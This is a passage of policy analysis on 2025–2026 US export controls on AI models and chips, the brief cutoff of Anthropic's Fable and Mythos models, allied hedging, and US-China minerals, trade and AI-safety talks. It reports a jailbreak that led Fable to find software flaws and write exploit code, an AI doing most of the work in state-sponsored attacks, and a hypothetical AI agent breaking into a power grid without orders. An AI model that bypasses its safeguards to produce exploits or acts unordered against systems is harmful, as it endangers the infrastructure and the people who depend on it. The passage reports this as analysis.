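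Dropping the rule in May 2025 may have helped China. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country. After the rule was dropped, some were unsure whether they still did, and officials did not confirm it until 31 May 2026, according to Baker McKenzie. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that American firms may have been selling to such subsidiaries for over a year. The November 2026 licence rule for five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, was a later attempt to stop chips from reaching China through friendly states.

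### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Earlier that month the European Union had negotiated access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

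Three days after the release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

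The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. With it, Fable identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code, but the company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Officials may also have acted partly out of fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities, according to a single-source report mentioned by Tech Policy Press.

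The order stretched the law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS had said in three earlier opinions that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to let BIS control such access. The order also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied equally to Canadians and Germans. An American customer with employees in Canada sued.

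On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to an approved group of organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. All were American, but their foreign employees could also use the model. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still in talks with the government about when its foreign partners could use Mythos.

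The US government published no general criteria for such decisions. That same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request. Fortune (2026) described the result as a licensing system that officials denied running.

### Safety or advantage

Any customer could misuse a model that can find serious software flaws. In 2025 a group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored used ordinary commercial accounts on the company's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If a government learns that a much stronger model has a flaw in its safeguards, it can reasonably stop access first and investigate afterwards. Being in a friendly country doesn't guarantee that a customer is safe, since the customer may be a front for someone else.

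But this argument applies to Americans too. A criminal in Ohio could use Fable to attack a hospital as easily as a criminal in Lyon could. If the aim is safety, a control should depend on what the model can do and how well the company vets its users, and it should end when the danger does. A control meant to preserve a lead over a rival depends more on nationality and makes sense for as long as the lead is worth having.

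By this test, the June order had mixed aims. It singled out foreigners, which suggests the aim was advantage, but it ended soon after Anthropic fixed the fault, which suggests safety. The first approved users were American organisations, which fits either aim because Washington could probably vet them fastest.

One rule can both improve security and preserve an American lead. Denying a Chinese intelligence service access to Mythos makes an attack on a power grid less likely and also stops Chinese developers from training their own models on Mythos's answers. The diffusion rule's security standards would have protected model weights from any thief, while its requirement that American companies keep half their computing power in the United States looks more like an attempt to preserve a lead.

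Allies have more reason to accept a control if they believe it is about safety, so mixed motives can make a genuine warning less convincing. In late September 2026 the White House asked American developers to stop giving early versions of their models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI for dangers. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that officials thought Americans should be the first to test American models, and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new Mythos 5.1. The request is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a second group of testers may find faults the first missed. The institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release. The White House reversed its position in October, and Butcher (2026) called this a big win for Britain in *UK to call for AI security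 as White House reverses ban*.

Export controls may also do little for safety if similar models are available elsewhere. In the online magazine Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading and that the United States should regulate it better at home. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven with their safeguards off. The United States therefore had a lead to protect, but Kimi's success showed that an attacker did not necessarily need an American model.

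### Access that a government can revoke

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, the British computer scientists Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that the June order showed that Washington can cut off any country that uses American AI over the internet, even an ally, within days and without notice. Until then, the risk had been theoretical. It matters for security as well as business, because defenders increasingly need strong models to find flaws before attackers do.

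Some compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. European satellite makers also learned to do without American parts after 1999.

Matching the best AI models would be much harder. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training a leading model has risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. National projects meant to provide independence from the United States also tend to rely on it. About 70 percent of the projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American.

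A country can more easily afford to match an older model than a leading one. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so matching a two-year-old model takes about an eighth of the computing it originally did. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most governments not to try to keep up with the leaders. They recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keeping an open-weight model on domestic computers as a backup.

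For a European company, keeping a backup may make more sense than abandoning American AI. Suppose the best American model is worth €1 million a year more to the company than an open-weight one, but a sudden cutoff would cost it €5 million. If a backup that prevents this loss costs €200,000 a year, it is worth paying for when the chance of a cutoff is above 4 percent a year. After June 2026, a cautious company could easily put the risk higher than that. Giving up the American model would cost the full €1 million a year, so in this example it is always worse than keeping both.

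Many of the best backups are Chinese. Gordon (2026) reports in Fortune that a million tokens (word fragments) of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. But the supply of new models is not guaranteed, because Beijing could halt releases, and in July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on access to Chinese models. Large models also need expensive hardware, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3.

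### What allies said and what they did

Allied leaders complained quickly. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not rely on models that Washington might switch off overnight, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Europe needed to catch up on technology. More than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts called for an end to the restrictions. *Dependence Day?*, a paper from France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, treated the cutoff as part of America's "technological containment" strategy.

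It is harder to show that allies changed their behaviour. An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. That is plausible, but the best evidence would be their spending on American and Chinese models before and after June. The security researcher Niels Provos says in Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* that the order gave companies an incentive to use Chinese models, but this is also a prediction rather than a measurement.

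The German Marshall Fund reports that the domestic intelligence agencies of France and Germany replaced the American data-analysis company Palantir with European alternatives. But Palantir did not make the models that Washington had cut off, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to choose a data-analysis system within a few weeks. Much of the spending on sovereign AI also came before the order. Britain set up its Sovereign AI Unit in 2025, and the European Union had already planned to raise €200 billion for AI.

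The same governments also tried to get more access to American AI. Days after the cutoff, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies met in France and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The European Commission also sought secure access to advanced systems in its July plan for AI and cybersecurity. So far allies seem to be staying with American AI, while hedging against another cutoff and bargaining for better terms.

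Woodward and Rogoyski admit that they are generalising from one brief episode, but argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown it works. The request to withhold models from Britain came the month after their paper appeared. Its reversal within weeks suggests a close ally can regain access quickly.

The harm to the alliance may appear in other areas. In November 2026 Trump's plan to upgrade an American-led AI alliance met resistance in Europe (Euronews, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026). The June order may not have caused this, but a dispute over access to models could make the Netherlands or Japan less willing to help restrict chipmaking machines. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle such disputes early.

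Woodward and Rogoyski want Washington to publish its criteria for cutting off access, consult allies first and exempt allied cyber defenders. Under those terms, the Commerce Department could still have stopped public access to Fable in June while Anthropic repaired its safeguards, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency could have kept its access to Mythos.

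## Chinese retaliation, trade truce and AI safety talks, 2025–2026

America's allies responded to the AI controls of 2025–26 mainly by complaining and bargaining. China had more leverage because it refines minerals that American factories need. It restricted exports of these minerals several times while negotiating with the Trump administration about trade and AI, so this case tests the provocation, exposure and influence claims together.

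### China's hold on critical minerals

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mines about 70 percent of the world's supply. It refines more than 90 percent, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It also produces nearly all raw gallium and about 60 percent of refined germanium worldwide, which manufacturers use in chips and optical equipment. Other countries have the ores, but new refineries take years to build.

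China had used this power long before Washington restricted AI chips, when it held back rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. This supports the exposure claim, because Japan had imposed no chip controls and was vulnerable because it depended on China. Japan then found other suppliers and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. The substitution claim therefore applies to Beijing's restrictions as well as Washington's.

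### Export controls on the American model

In April 2025 China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. The magnets are a small part of a car's cost, but a factory cannot finish the car without them. The resulting shortages threatened production in the United States and Europe, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May.

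In October 2025 China added five more elements to its export controls and, for the first time, claimed authority over rare-earth goods made abroad. Foreign manufacturers would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, or parts containing them, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. The usual American threshold is 25 percent. The Chinese rule also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese refining or magnet-making technology, much like the American foreign direct product rule. Chinese officials would have decided case by case whether rare earths could go to factories making advanced chips, giving Beijing some power over the same factories that Washington uses to restrict China.

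| Date | American measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Restricted memory for AI chips and put 140 more names on the Entity List | Banned most sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Announced tariffs on most countries, then raised those on China to 145 percent | Required licences for seven rare earths and raised its own tariffs to 125 percent |
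| September 2025 | Extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Announced the October rare-earth rules |
| July 2026 | Restricted more Chinese equipment and listed over 40 companies over forced labour | Tightened controls on drone parts, among other measures |
| November 2026 | Limited Chinese companies' use of AI chips abroad | Threatened countermeasures |

China's gallium ban came one day after the December 2024 chip controls, so it is good evidence that restriction provokes retaliation. The April 2025 licence requirements came two days after Trump announced his tariffs, which were probably the immediate cause. The October rules came ten days after the Entity List change, but Chinese officials probably needed longer than that to write such detailed rules, so they may have had them ready for the next dispute.

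### The Busan truce and its extensions

Trump responded to the October rules by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff. On 30 October 2025, he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. The United States lowered its tariffs by 10 percentage points and suspended the new ownership rule for a year. China suspended the October rules for a year, before the part on foreign-made goods took effect. It also promised to buy soybeans and to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The United States kept its main chip controls, and China kept its April licence requirements.

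The truce did not cover everything. In August 2026 China announced several countermeasures, which Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) lists. China tightened controls on drone parts, stopped using American certification bodies for some factory inspections, opened a security investigation into imported office printers and copiers, and put six American organisations on a sanctions list. The Commerce Ministry said it was responding to import restrictions by the US Federal Communications Commission and to the forced-labour listings, and did not mention the chip controls. Washington had announced the forced-labour listings the day after a call between the two countries' trade negotiators.

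China's Commerce Ministry responded to the November 2026 chip rule by threatening countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction". China had, however, claimed similar authority over foreign goods a year earlier. By early December Beijing had apparently not carried out the threat.

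China had even renewed a concession a week after the threat. Its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November 2026, and three days before then it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on selling dual-use goods to the American military stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China had already extended its suspension of the October rare-earth rules to 10 January, when the wider truce also expires. The earlier suspensions lasted a year, but these extensions last only two months, so China can soon threaten to end the suspensions again.

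### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit announced a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and said that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of rare earths and other minerals. The fact sheet did not mention AI. Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed AI safeguards but signed nothing.

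Xi came to Washington in September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged Trump to support AI safeguards, while Trump resisted limits on the technology. The two governments still agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both official accounts include these promises, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists no duty to report an accident or slow any project. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would count, or what each government would have to tell the other.

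At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the only details. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A missile-defence system that fires automatically because people react too slowly would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

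| Subject | What the governments announced | What remained unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | Washington: China will address shortages | Shipments still far below their level before the 2025 trade war |
| Tariffs | Both: cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country | Final terms |
| AI dialogue | Both: exchange views, meeting again by November | Any rules for developers |
| AI incident channel | Both: set one up | Which incidents count and what to report |
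| Military crises | Beijing: conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" | The memorandum |
| Military AI | Bessent: keep humans involved | A public text and a way to check |

The working bodies have at least begun to meet. Ng reports that officials held the Board of Trade's first meeting by video on 13 November. Two days earlier, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the AI dialogue had started.

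### Leverage or provocation

Supporters of the chip controls can argue that the controls gave Washington something to trade. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the administration had included sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in a deal over rare-earth magnets. A chip control thus helped end a magnet shortage that had resulted from the tariffs. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (May 2026) judged that Beijing was trying to forestall new tariffs and export controls. If so, Washington may have gained some leverage just by not imposing them.

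The controls did not prevent talks. The two governments agreed on the AI dialogue nearly four years after the first big chip controls. Xi met Trump on the day the November rule took effect, and Beijing renewed the mineral suspension five days later. When the United States took an earlier step to close chip loopholes in June, China responded only with a verbal protest, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

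Critics can reply that the controls provoked retaliation that forced the United States to make concessions. The October 2025 dispute fits this view best. Washington extended its Entity List, and China announced the rare-earth rules. Within weeks, Washington suspended the extension in return for China suspending rules it had announced only that month. In the magnet deal, the United States similarly gave up a restriction to regain minerals it had been able to buy before April 2025. Such bargains show that controls have value in negotiations, but they leave the United States no better off than before the dispute.

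China has also been slow to keep its promises. By November 2026 it was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for the year but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official quoted in the article, said the Chinese had learned to keep their promises "step by step". Undelivered concessions give Beijing something to withdraw if Washington imposes new restrictions. This record is weak support for the influence claim, since negotiation secured some trade and regular meetings but changed China's conduct only a little.

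Neither view explains why China retaliated over drones and forced-labour listings in August but apparently not over AI chips in November. China may have wanted to protect the December summit in Miami, or to wait until the truce expired. Chip controls may also hurt China less now that it limits imports even of the chips Washington allows. If China does not want those chips, permission to buy them is worth little in negotiations, though Washington could still offer to relax its limits on chipmaking machines.

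The threat of retaliation should weaken if the United States finds other suppliers. In 2025 the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs America's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price. Until such projects can replace Chinese refineries, the United States has to weigh each new control against what China could withhold in response.

### Why AI gives rivals a reason to talk

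A government that cares about relative power may refuse a trade deal if its rival would gain more from it. It has more reason to cooperate on preventing AI accidents, because the damage might cross borders. If developers in either country lost control of an AI system that could break into computer networks, it might disable hospitals and banks in both. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described AI as a risk the United States and China share.

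Each country has an interest in the other's safety. If developers in each country had a 2 percent chance every year of causing a disaster that harmed both, the annual chance of at least one disaster would be just under 4 percent. The United States could cut that to 2 percent by making its own AI perfectly safe, but the total would also fall to about 2 percent if both countries halved their risks. Helping China to avoid accidents could therefore protect Americans as much as further safety work at home, and it might cost less.

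The incident channel addresses a narrower danger, that one government will mistake an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid without orders, Beijing might assume that Washington had sent it. It could help for American officials to call and explain that it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack might say the same. To be believed, they would need to share evidence, such as records of what the agent had done, and help stop the agent. The two governments would have to agree in advance on what to share, but they do not seem to have done so.

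Some people compare the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963 while CoCom's embargo was in force, so rivals can restrict trade and still cooperate against a shared danger. Supporters of chip controls can also argue that a China with fewer chips will build less dangerous AI. Bessent says a technological lead is America's best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But a Chinese company that is short of chips and trying to catch up may use less computing power for safety tests.

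Safety cooperation could also transfer technology, because methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful. But a warning about a dangerous fault reveals much less than a training method does, so the United States could share warnings while keeping most of its technical lead.

The AI talks are still tied to the trade dispute. China's Commerce Ministry said the first dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China has broken off safety talks over other disputes before, as in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks over US weapons sales to Taiwan. If the trade truce collapsed in January, the AI talks could end with it, just when the two governments were most likely to suspect each other of an attack. They could reduce this danger by agreeing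 to keep the incident channel open whatever happens to tariffs, minerals and chips.
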